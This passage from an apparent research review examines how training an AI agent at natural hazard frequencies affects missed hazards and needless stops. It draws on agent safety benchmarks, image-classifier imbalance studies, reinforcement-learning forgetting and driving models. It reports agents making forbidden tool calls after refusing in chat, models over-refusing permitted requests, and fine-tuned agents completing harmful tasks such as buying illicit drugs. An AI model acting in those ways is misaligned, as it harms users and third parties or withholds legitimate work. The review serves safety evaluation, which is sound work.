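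The benefit of practice may be just as specific. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that occasional practice trials with known targets reduced misses, and that the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in practice. An agent that passes a test on overwritten drafts may therefore still fail on exposed passwords. Scoring each hazard type separately requires many test cases. If 300 hazards are spread evenly over ten types, each type has 30, and catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that type is below about 10%.

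Developers should also score hazards by how clear the warning signs are, because a lower hazard rate justifies fewer stops only in ambiguous cases. Suppose blatant hazards have a sensitivity (d') of 4 and ambiguous ones a d' of 1.5. When pure recalibration lowers false alarms from 30% to 15%, the hit rate for ambiguous hazards falls from 84% to 68%, while the rate for blatant hazards stays above 99.8%. If the agent begins to miss one blatant hazard in ten, recalibration cannot explain the misses.

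### Tests that score both errors in agents

Some agent benchmarks now measure both misses and needless refusals. ToolEmu, the simulated-tool benchmark that Plaut used, scores safety and helpfulness separately. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts each run into one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate. The indeterminate category covers runs in which a tool or the environment fails, so that these failures aren't counted as caution.

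A BLINDSPOT run is a conversation between a simulated user and an agent with working tools, lasting about 15 turns on average. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a sales report, then asks for individual customers' records, and then claims that a manager has approved sending them outside the company. Grading is based mainly on what the agent executed and what the rules allowed at that moment. Model judges and human reviewers assess cases that need interpretation. Many attacks have a "safe twin", a closely matched request that the rules permit.

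The table gives results for four of the 13 models. The last two columns use the formulas above, with unsafe completions counted as misses and refusals of safe twins as false alarms.

| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals of safe twins | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 6% | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 9% | 2.8 | −0.1 |
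| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 32% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On this reading, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B distinguish permitted from prohibited requests about equally well, but Opus refuses more readily. Mistral Large 3 refuses twice as many safe twins as Opus and is still far less safe, so its problem is a weaker ability to tell the two kinds of request apart rather than too little caution. The values are rough because a model's unsafe completions and correct refusals do not add up to 100% in the published results, which Asif and colleagues call preliminary.

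Short tests would have made several of these models look safer. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% when the conversation ended after one turn and 22% when it ran to full length. Repeated runs also revealed more failures. GPT-4o failed at least once in 23% of its test configurations after one run and in 42% after five. A comparison of an agent before and after its last training stage should therefore use full-length episodes and repeat each one.

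BLINDSPOT would suit such a comparison, but it covers only some of the hazards the file agent needs to be tested on. Its hazards come from users who push against the rules and from planted or outdated information. To test a hazard with no attacker, such as a folder that holds the only copy of a contract, developers would have to build their own matched pairs of folders with similar names and dates, where only one folder in each pair is backed up elsewhere.

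### Why chat refusals are a poor substitute

Testing refusals in chat is much cheaper than running an agent with tools, but it is a poor predictor of what the agent will do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without the required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden call when the model had tools and ordinary instructions.

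The refusal rate in chat did not indicate which models would go on to make forbidden calls on requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and then made forbidden calls on 52% of those. Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% and made forbidden calls on 23% of those. System prompts with explicit safety reminders narrowed the gap in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

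Part of the gap may come from wording, since only the requests in the tool condition named particular tools. The models also made single tool calls that were never executed, so the experiment does not cover an agent that discovers the danger midway through a task. Still, a developer who judged a natural-frequency stage by chat refusals could see the refusal rate fall to a sensible level but learn little about which files the agent would now delete.

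Counting only forbidden calls can also mislead. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, 10%, but much of its apparent safety came from seldom acting at all. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. On harmless requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

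## Image classifiers trained on balanced data and then on natural data

Since at least 2015, image recognition researchers have trained networks first on balanced data and then on natural-frequency data, a method called two-phase training. These networks label pictures and take no actions, but every picture has a known label, so researchers can count misses and false alarms exactly.

An image classifier has feature layers, which turn a picture into numbers that describe its edges, textures and shapes, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. In the first stage of two-phase training, the training data contains rare classes about as often as common ones, so the feature layers learn to describe both. A second stage on natural-frequency data then teaches the network how common each class is. Researchers often freeze the feature layers in this stage, so that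 training updates only the output layer. The network then keeps the features it learned for a rare class, although the output layer may stop using them.

### Brain tumours and plankton

Havaei, Davy and colleagues (*Brain Tumor Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, 2015) trained a network to label each point in a brain scan as healthy or as one of four types of tumour tissue. About 98% of the points are healthy, and the rarest tumour type makes up 0.12%. They first trained the network on all five labels in equal proportion, then retrained only the output layer on labels close to their natural frequencies.

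Before the last stage, the network found 96% of the tumour tissue in the test scans, and 67% of the points it marked were tumour. Afterwards, it found 80%, and 93% of the points it marked were tumour. (The paper calls the second measure "specificity", but the values fit its other scores only if they are precision, the share of marks that are correct.) For every 1,000 tumour points, the network missed 200 after the last stage instead of 40, and wrongly marked about 60 healthy points instead of about 470.

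Havaei and colleagues conclude that the last stage always improves performance. They rely mainly on the Dice score, also called F1, which rose from 0.78 to 0.85. This score combines precision with the share of tumour found, and it counts a missed tumour point and a false mark as equally bad. If missing a tumour point is more than about 2.6 times as bad as marking a healthy one, the last stage made the network worse.

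Most of the change looks like recalibration. If 2% of the points in the test scans are tumour, the false-alarm rate fell from about 1% to 0.1%, and d' fell from about 4.1 to 3.9. With d' unchanged, the network would have found about 86% of the tumour at the new false-alarm rate, so the stricter cut-off explains roughly 10 of the 16 percentage points it lost. The estimate is rough because it uses rounded scores and assumes bell curves of equal width.

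The last stage can also give the rare class less weight than its natural frequency would. *Segmentation of Glioma Tumors in Brain Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a 2017 paper that reuses the method, also updates only the output layer on data that are 98% healthy. But it gives each healthy example four to eight times the weight of a tumour example, which lowers the effective share of tumour from 2% to about 0.5% or less.

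Lee, Park and Kim (2016), in *Plankton classification on imbalanced large scale database via convolutional neural networks*, used a database of more than 3 million images in over 100 classes, with over 90% of the images in five classes. They cut each large class to at most 5,000 images, trained a network on this reduced set, and then fine-tuned it on the full database.

| Training data | F1, five largest classes | F1, all other classes |
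|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Reduced set only | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Reduced set, then natural | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The natural-frequency stage fully restored performance on the five largest classes but lowered F1 on the smaller classes by about a fifth. The smaller classes still scored twice as high as after training on natural data alone. When Lee and colleagues balanced the data by adding altered copies of rare images, the natural-frequency stage again helped the large classes and lowered F1 on the others by 15% to 17%.

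### Wildlife in the Serengeti

Malik, Wouters and colleagues (2021), in *Two-phase training mitigates class imbalance for camera trap image classification with CNNs*, took their method from the plankton study by Lee and colleagues. They describe that method as freezing the feature layers, but in their abstract Lee and colleagues call the last stage fine-tuning and name no layers. Malik and colleagues used 194,000 photographs from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park, sorted into 52 classes. Wildebeest, zebras and Thomson's gazelles make up just under 75% of the images, while the training set has eight pictures of genets and one of a rodent.

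Their network has 18 layers. In the last stage they froze 17 and updated only the final one, which holds 26,676 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. They compared four ways of making the first stage more balanced, though none of them made the classes equal:

- Oversampling repeated the images of smaller classes, up to ten times each and to at most 5,000 per class.
- Undersampling cut the three largest classes to 15,000 images each.
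- Two combined schemes used the same oversampling and cut the largest classes to 15,000 or to 5,000.

The table shows results before and after the natural-frequency stage. Recall is the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly, equivalent to a hit rate. The F1 and recall figures are averages that give rare and common classes equal weight.

| First stage | Accuracy | Average F1 | Average recall |
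|---|---|---|---|
| Natural data, no second stage | 85.3% | 0.394 | 35.6% |
| Oversampling | 83.3% → 85.3% | 0.384 → 0.401 | 36.9% → 36.4% |
| Undersampling | 80.1% → 84.9% | 0.368 → 0.415 | 35.9% → 36.5% |
| Combined, 15,000 | 83.5% → 84.5% | 0.418 → 0.409 | 40.9% → 35.6% |
| Combined, 5,000 | 73.4% → 80.7% | 0.362 → 0.400 | 39.7% → 34.4% |

Accuracy rose under all four schemes and F1 under three. Malik and colleagues conclude that two-phase training helps rare classes with little harm to common ones, and they treat the high F1 of the 15,000 scheme before its last stage as an anomaly. However, average recall fell by more than five points in the last stage under both combined schemes, erasing the network's entire recall gain over training on natural data alone. F1 rose under the 5,000 scheme only because average precision rose from 37% to 56%. A file agent that changed in this way would make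 fewer needless stops but also catch fewer of the rare hazards.

The method did little for the rarest animals. Sixteen classes had fewer than 50 training images each, and the test set held 33 images of them in total. The network trained only on natural data recognised one of the 33. After both stages, the oversampling and undersampling networks recognised two each, and 14 of the 16 classes stayed at zero recall. Both networks improved on some animals with more training images. They recognised 70% of hares (220 training images), up from 44%, and about 56% of lionesses (1,207), up from 28%. On waterbuck (78), they fell from two correct out of nine to none.

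Malik and colleagues give results by class only for the finished networks, so the zeros could mean either that the last stage erased those classes or that the first stage never taught them. The second explanation is more likely for these two networks, because losing a single class completely would lower average recall by 1.9 points, and the last stage changed it by about half a point in each. Ten copies of eight genet photographs also add little information to the original eight. An agent that fails on a rare hazard after its last stage may likewise never have learned to recognise it, so developers need to test each type of hazard before and after that stage.

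Malik and colleagues trained each network once, so differences of a point or less could be chance. They say they would like to repeat the experiments from different random starting points.

### Does the last stage reduce ability?

Accuracy and F1 both depend on where the network sets its cut-offs. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, used a measure that mostly doesn't, the area under the ROC curve. For a given class, it is the chance that a random picture of that class gets a higher score for it than a random picture of something else. Moving the cut-off leaves this ranking alone, so pure recalibration should leave the area unchanged. (This is exact for two classes and approximate for more, because a network's class scores must sum to 1.)

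Buda and colleagues trained 22,500 networks on handwritten digits, where common classes were up to 5,000 times as large as rare ones, and 640 on small photographs, where they were up to 50 times as large. In the last stage, they used a tenth of the earlier learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). On the photographs, they updated only the last two layers that have weights.

Two-phase training usually scored between training on natural data alone and training on balanced data alone. Balancing by oversampling was almost always better than leaving the data as they were, so adding a natural-frequency stage afterwards lowered the score. That stage seems to have made the networks somewhat worse at telling the classes apart, even when most layers stayed fixed. The output layer combines the features, and it probably does this less well for a rare class after training on few examples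 of it.

For the highest accuracy, Buda and colleagues recommend correcting each class's score for its frequency in the data, a prior adjustment like the one Saerens and colleagues use. This correction worked particularly well after oversampling. They did not try two-phase training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. At the most extreme imbalance on ImageNet, oversampling scored about 88 out of 100 and training on natural data about 90, so the advantage of balanced training may not extend to harder tasks. They warn that differences of one or two points could be variation between runs.

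The camera-trap results are compatible with these. Malik and colleagues tested on images at natural frequencies, where a network that overpredicts rare animals loses accuracy and precision. The last stage of training corrected the overprediction, and the resulting gain in those scores could have hidden some loss of underlying ability. If developers can adjust the cut-offs directly, they can get the same correction without that loss.

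### Ending on balanced data

Other researchers recommend the opposite order. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, first train on natural data with every example weighted equally. They then lower the learning rate and weight each class by the inverse of its size, so that all classes have equal influence. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) separates the stages more sharply, training the whole network on natural data and then either retraining the output layer on balanced data or rescaling that layer's weights, which needs no further training.

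The reason for this order is feature quality. Cao and colleagues compared features by training new output layers on them with a large balanced data set. Before the learning rate was lowered, balanced training had produced worse features than natural training. The 2019 decoupling study also found that natural sampling gave the best features. These results contradict the premise of two-phase training that the balanced stage produces better features for rare classes.

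The contradiction has limited bearing on agents, because the image studies don't test the kind of enrichment that agent developers can use. An image data set contains a fixed number of leopard photos, so balancing it means repeating those photos or discarding photos of zebras. Developers who enrich an agent's training can write new hazards, which adds information that natural data would not contain.

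The two orders also serve different goals. Cao and colleagues aim for low error on a balanced test, where every class is equally likely to appear, whereas Malik and colleagues tested at natural frequencies. A balanced test of the file agent would weight its miss rate and false-alarm rate equally. At the office's 1% hazard rate, that weighting suits harms about 100 times as bad as a stop (H = 100), and plain accuracy at natural frequency corresponds to H = 2. If the score counts all errors equally, developers who consider a lost file about as bad as 100 interruptions should therefore end training on data that are half hazards. For harms well between the two values, neither order gives the right cut-off.

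*Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a 2021 survey, describes SADE, a method that avoids assuming one set of class frequencies. It trains separate output modules for natural, equal and reversed frequencies, and uses unlabelled test data to learn how to combine them. This could suit developers who don't know how often hazards will occur, but an agent would need some equivalent of those modules.

### What applies to agents

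The most useful result for agents is that a network can keep the features for a rare class after it stops recognising that class. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023), describing earlier work, reports that retraining only the output layer on balanced data raises accuracy on rare classes without changing the features. If a natural-frequency stage makes an agent miss hazards in the same way, developers might restore the behaviour with a little training instead of repeating the whole enriched stage. They would also have reason to change as little of the agent as possible in the last stage.

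The right part to change is much harder to find in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier's output layer has separate weights for leopards, so researchers can adjust how readily the network reports one. A language model's output layer scores possible next tokens, and the file agent uses many of the same tokens to delete a temporary folder as to delete the only copy of a contract. Retraining that layer would therefore alter everything the agent writes without isolating the decision to stop. A classifier also has all its evidence in the picture, whereas an agent has to gather some of its evidence by checking, and it loses some of what it needs if it checks less often after its last training stage.

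None of these image studies penalizes some mistakes much more than others. Apart from any weighting by class size, mistaking a leopard for a zebra counts as much as mistaking a zebra for a leopard. Better accuracy or F1 therefore can't show that a last stage of training on natural data is safe for an agent whose rarest errors are also its worst.

The image networks also had correct labels throughout. When a leopard appeared in the natural-frequency stage, the network received the right answer even if it had given the wrong one, so each rare picture pushed it back towards recognising leopards. Demonstrations can do the same for an agent. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent learns only from actions it has tried. If it never checks a folder in training, it cannot learn from rewards that checking would have saved the contract.

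## Reinforcement learning agents that seldom meet a hazard

Once a reinforcement learning agent reliably avoids a hazard, it stops producing the experience that taught it to do so. Its training data can then contain fewer hazards than the environment it works in.

Early in its enriched stage, the file agent might stop at only half of the hazards. Over 10,000 episodes with a 30% hazard rate, it would then destroy something important 1,500 times and get a low score each time. In a natural-frequency stage of the same length, with a 1% hazard rate, an agent that stops at 95% of hazards would destroy something important only five times. It would therefore see the result of ignoring a hazard in one episode in 2,000.

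The agent may also learn little from the hazards it handles correctly. Under the group scoring that Kang and colleagues use, an agent with a 95% chance of stopping will stop in all eight attempts at about two hazards in three. If those attempts all score the same, they earn no credit. With a 99% chance of stopping, the agent will stop in all eight attempts at more than nine hazards in ten. Ordinary episodes meanwhile keep changing the weights that the safe response depends on.

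If the agent's response to the hazard weakens, the agent repeats the mistake, receives a penalty and relearns. We should therefore expect lapses to recur as long as the agent keeps encountering the hazard.

### Recurring lapses in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed such lapses in an agent that learned the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. For about the first four hours, a person blocked every move into that zone and penalised the agent for trying.

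In one version of the experiment, the blocking then ended but the penalty remained. The penalty was larger than the maximum reward for an episode, so entering the zone was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

In another version, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. To investigate the cause of the lapses, Saunders and colleagues counted how often this blocked agent tried to enter the zone. They compared an agent that was still learning with one whose weights they had frozen by setting the learning rate to zero. They also compared the usual, partly random way of choosing actions with always taking the most probable action.

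| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not stop the agent from attempting catastrophic actions while it was learning. Only freezing the weights lowered the rate, so Saunders and colleagues attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and three in ten. A test at one point in training is therefore a poor guide to the agent's behaviour a little later, and an agent frozen when that probability was high would presumably do much worse than the table suggests.

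As the agent in this experiment learned to avoid catastrophes, it soon produced few examples of them to train on. The rate fell from about one observation in 166 to about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 labelled catastrophes to train their classifier, and collecting them took a person about four hours with an untrained agent. They estimate that it would have taken 110 days with an agent that already avoided the zone, which is the kind of agent a natural-frequency stage starts with.

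The Pong agent can enter the forbidden zone at any time, so a lapse soon brings a penalty. The file agent encounters a hazard only when one arises in the office, so if it forgets how to handle a rare one, it may not relearn the right response before training ends. However, the file agent is a language model whose training text included a great deal about lost files, which may make its caution more durable than that of the Pong agent, a small network trained only on Pong.

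### Storing the memory of danger separately

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same pattern in an even simpler game. The player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. It has one hidden layer of 128 units.

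The network soon learned to turn back before the edge. With further training, it collapsed to always walking uphill and fell again. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. Once falls make up only a tiny part of the training data, few examples contradict the rule that higher is better. They argue that this happens even if the agent learns from a uniform sample of all its past experience, because safe experience keeps accumulating. An agent that stored a separate value for each state in a table would not have this problem, because updating one value would not change the others.

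Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise danger:

1. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger store. Earlier states go into a safe store.
2. The second network, or fear model, learns to predict whether a state leads to catastrophe within that number of steps. Half of its training examples come from each store, however rare catastrophes have become.
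3. During the agent's own training, the method subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a fixed "fear factor", from the value of moving into a state.

In the hill game, the danger store held the last five states before each fall, and the fear factor was 40. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead of five for a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, because five steps before a failure, the agent sometimes could no longer save the pole. In all three Atari games tested, agents with a fear model earned more reward than agents without one, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often.

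Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often when training the original network, without a fear model. On their toy problems, this did no better than ordinary training. Extra exposure to old mistakes may therefore not be enough unless the agent also learns to recognise when it is approaching one.

Intrinsic fear in effect keeps the fear model in an enriched stage permanently, so it could cause the excess caution that a natural-frequency stage is meant to remove. Trained at a 50% hazard rate, a perfect fear model would give the folder that nobody has opened for a year an 83% chance of being a hazard, when the true chance in the office is 4.8%. Lowering the fear factor would not solve this. In the office, the folder with the only copy of the contract is about 19 times as likely to be a hazard as the unopened folder, but the fear model's estimate for it would be only 1.2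 times as high. A fear factor low enough for the unopened folder would therefore be far too low for the folder with the only copy.

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the fear factor multiplied by the share of time that the best policy spends in those states. This bound is useful in the hill game, where the agent can stay away from the edge. But about a tenth of office episodes involve a folder that nobody has opened for a year, so with a fear factor of 40 the bound would be 4, which exceeds the maximum possible average reward of 1. Developers could instead use the correction of Saerens and colleagues to adjust the fear model's probabilities to the office's hazard rate. This would preserve what the model has learned about danger and remove the excess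 caution without retraining the agent, provided that the model's probabilities were accurate.

A stricter way to prevent forgetting is to keep a record of mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, keep a table of every state-action pair that has caused a catastrophe and forbid the agent to repeat any of them. Several agents can share the table, and later training cannot erase it. They designed it for rare events that follow a long-tailed distribution, such as a dog running in front of a car. But the table covers only exact repetitions, so an entry for the loss of one contract would not prevent the loss of another.

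### Hidden ice on a race track

Jiang and colleagues tested natural-frequency training more directly, in a driving game with invisible ice. Each section of track has a chance of being icy, and on ice the car can neither accelerate nor brake. The ice rate varies between tracks and follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with an average of about 6%. Only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate of 40% or more. The agent earns more reward the further and faster it drives.

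Jiang and colleagues trained agents in four ways, with ten runs of each. One method drew complete tracks at random from the natural distribution. The other three used a curriculum, which selects tracks where the agent seems to have the most to learn. Of these three, the first left the resulting ice rates uncorrected. The second let the curriculum choose the shape of the track but always drew the ice at its natural rate. The third, SAMPLR, let the curriculum choose both, and corrected the training updates by redrawing the hidden features, as described earlier. The researchers call the results fictitious transitions. Agents from all four methods then drove Formula 1 tracks that they had not seen in training.

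| Training method | Natural ice | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks, natural ice | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 | −131 |
| Curriculum, uncorrected ice | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 | −151 |
| Curriculum, natural ice | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 | −139 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 | −111 |

SAMPLR and the curriculum with natural ice did equally well on the natural distribution, where both scores have a standard error of 6. At 40% ice, SAMPLR scored 195 and the curriculum scored 75. This difference barely affects the average over natural tracks, because a gain of 120 points on one track in 2,100 raises the average by less than 0.1.

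SAMPLR works with two copies of the simulator. For each training step:

1. The second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion from the first.
2. The program estimates the track's ice rate from the natural distribution and the sections that the car has already driven. The average estimate is (1 + icy sections) ÷ (16 + all sections driven).
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the ice on the sections ahead according to this estimate.
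4. The agent chooses an action and learns from its result in the second simulator, while the first continues along the track that the curriculum chose.

On a track with 40% ice, the estimate starts at about 6%. It rises to 25% after 20 sections, eight of them icy, and to 35% after 100 sections, 40 of them icy. The agent gets plenty of practice on ice, but only after it has seen evidence that the track is icy. At the start of a drive, it learns from the ice rate it would meet in use. A file agent trained this way could spend much of its time in badly run offices without learning to expect missing backups in every new office.

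This experiment shows how much an agent can fail to learn about rare conditions when it trains only at natural frequency. It doesn't show how fast an existing skill would fade, because Jiang and colleagues did not first train an agent on icy tracks and then return it to natural ones. It doesn't demonstrate excess caution either. The uncorrected curriculum scored worst, but it gave its agent less ice than natural sampling did, probably because ice-free tracks offer more reward to gain. Its score on natural ice was also only 38 points below that of random tracks, and each score has a standard error of more than 20.

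### A gradual return to natural weights

The closest precedent for a gradual return to natural frequencies comes from experience replay, in which an agent stores its experiences and learns from each of them several times. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed how often the agent revisits each one. Their method favours experiences that surprised the agent, meaning that the result differed most from its estimate. Since this distorts the frequencies, each experience gets a corrective weight:

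weight = (1 ÷ (N × P))^β

N is the number of stored experiences, and P is the probability of drawing this one. The weights make no correction when β is 0 and fully restore the frequencies in the store when β is 1. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it steadily to reach 1 at the end of training. They reason that a small distortion matters little while the agent's behaviour is still changing, and matters most when the agent settles on its final policy.

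Suppose that hazards make up 1% of the file agent's stored experiences but 30% of those drawn for training. With β at 0.4, hazards make up about 9% of the total weight. This falls to 3% when β is 0.7 and to 1% when β is 1. As with other importance weights, each batch still contains as many hazards, but each one changes the agent less.

Prioritised replay improved a deep Q-network's scores on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human performance. These tests measure how well and how fast the agent learned to play. Schaul and colleagues did not investigate whether the rising correction made agents less cautious or preserved their response to rare dangers.

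The correction also restores the frequencies in the agent's memory, which can differ from those in the world. If the agent has learned to avoid a hazard, its recent memories contain few harmful results, and "natural" weighting keeps them rare. In these experiments the memory held only the last million experiences, so older mistakes eventually dropped out. Developers who want true natural weights would have to keep the hazards from the enriched stage in memory and calculate the weights from an outside estimate of the office's hazard rate.

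Full correction also isn't always the goal. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of five digits, then tested the network on all ten equally. Prioritised sampling beat uniform sampling, but they had set β to 0, which applies no correction and suits a balanced test. In work on language models, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same gradual increase of β to 1.

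### Driving models after training on ordinary traffic

Larger driving models show a similar loss of hazard responses. However, none of the 2025 and 2026 driving studies discussed below returns a hazard-trained model to natural frequencies. The closest, *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), tested six models that plan a car's path from camera images and are built on pretrained language, image or video models. It inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, directly in the car's path, and compared each model's plans with and without the object.

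Developers had released two of the models at several stages of training, which used mostly uneventful driving. The table gives a general driving score and how much seeing the object raised the share of safe plans. These results are for speeds below 20 km/h and objects two seconds ahead.

| Model and latest training stage | Driving score | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model adapted to driving | 84.1 | +5.0 points | +10.4 points |
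| ReCogDrive, imitation of human drivers | 86.5 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation of human drivers | 90.3 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

In both models, each later stage improved ordinary driving and weakened the response to hazards. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that optimising for ordinary driving can degrade the handling of dangerous scenes. The largest drop is hard to interpret, because the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path also changed between its first two stages. Neither model had an enriched stage beforehand, so the later stages weakened an already weak response that did not come from safety training.

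Reinforcement learning would have had difficulty restoring the response. Theodoridis and colleagues took ReCogDrive after its imitation stage and had it plan 32 paths for each of 300 hazardous scenes. The paths' scores differed enough to change the model in only 26% of the scenes, and training would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3%. Because all the scenes were hazardous, the obstacle was the model's behaviour, not the hazard rate. If a natural-frequency stage eroded a file agent's caution this far, adding a few more hazards to the same kind of training would probably not restore it.

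Training on demonstrations worked much better. The researchers calculated paths on which the car brakes before reaching the object, then fine-tuned ReCogDrive on equal parts hazardous scenes, scenes with the same objects outside the car's path, and ordinary scenes. After 276 updates, the share of safe plans was 41.4 percentage points higher when the object was visible, compared with 0.5 points before fine-tuning. The driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which were absent from the new training data, and its share of safe plans for unedited images of stationary vehicles rose from 7% to 54%.

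This fine-tuning changed only the part of the model that produces the path, so the rest probably recognised blocked roads already. In this respect the model resembles the image classifiers that kept their features for rare classes after they stopped predicting those classes. Two other models in the study, which write out their reasoning before they plan, usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop for an inserted pedestrian, but most of their plans still led to a collision. Developers who check only an agent's written reasoning after its last training stage could miss the same failure.

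Ending training on data that was one-third hazards caused little measurable overcaution. The fine-tuned model planned a drive at least 20% shorter in only 0.9% of the original scenes. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the images, so this result is consistent with the theory for clear hazards. The harmless scenes with the same objects probably also helped, by teaching the model to brake for a blocked path and not for every pedestrian. A folder of ambiguous scenes would be a harder test.

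Other recent driving research also adds hazards late in training. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) fine-tuned a planner on its original data plus a share of generated hazards, which lowered its failure rate on critical scenarios from 36.8% to 34.0%. *CriticalScenes* (2026) used equal numbers of ordinary and critical scenes. One of its planners performed best after two passes through the data and then got worse. In *MindDrive* (2025), success on driving tasks also fell, from 55% to 45%, as reinforcement learning continued past its best point. The paper attributes the fall to forgetting, but the figure covers driving in general, not only hazards.

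*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) tests whether to reward a driving model for progress or for safety first. Rewarding progress first and safety last gave the best overall driving score. The opposite order, which is closer to ending an agent's training on ordinary work, did worse. The study changed the reward but not the hazard rate, so it is only indirect evidence against ending training on natural-frequency data. Adding a safety reward for keeping a longer time to collision made the model too conservative and lowered its overall score. Some excess caution may therefore come from the reward, and lowering the hazard rate would not remove it.

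An agent can also become less cautious through more practice with a hazard. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained a simulated car on pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle, with an expert taking control when the risk rose. The car drove conservatively at first, but later drove confidently at steady speeds.

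## Language-model agents given further training after safety training

No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent on hazard-heavy data, continued training it on data with hazards at their natural frequency, and measured both missed hazards and needless stops. Recent studies mostly train agents for safety and usefulness together. Kang and colleagues list four such methods, including those in *AgentAlign* and *RUBAS*. Joint training can't show how a later training stage affects caution an agent has already learned.

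The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies that took a model with some safety training, trained it further for another purpose, and tested it again. A natural-frequency stage would contain a few hazards, but the later training in most of these studies contained none, and in the closest study it consisted almost entirely of hazards.

### Refusals after training on ordinary tasks

Qi, Zeng and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by reporting that benign fine-tuning (further training on data with no harmful content or requests) could weaken a chat model's refusals. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same effect in agents. They took models that already refused some harmful requests and applied supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of ordinary web or programming tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused an instruction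 to buy cocaine in a simulated shop before this training, but clicked on the link to the illicit substances afterwards.

The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. Separate benchmarks supplied the ordinary and the harmful tasks.

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.8% |
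| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.5% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, programming | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, programming | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
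| Gemini 2.0 Flash, programming | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight comparisons, but part of the rise may have come from the models becoming more capable. Llama's harmful completions on the web rose by 31.5 points while its refusals fell by 19.2, so at least 12.3 points of the rise came from tasks it had previously neither refused nor completed. GLM's refusals of harmful web tasks did not change, but its completions of them rose by 34 points.

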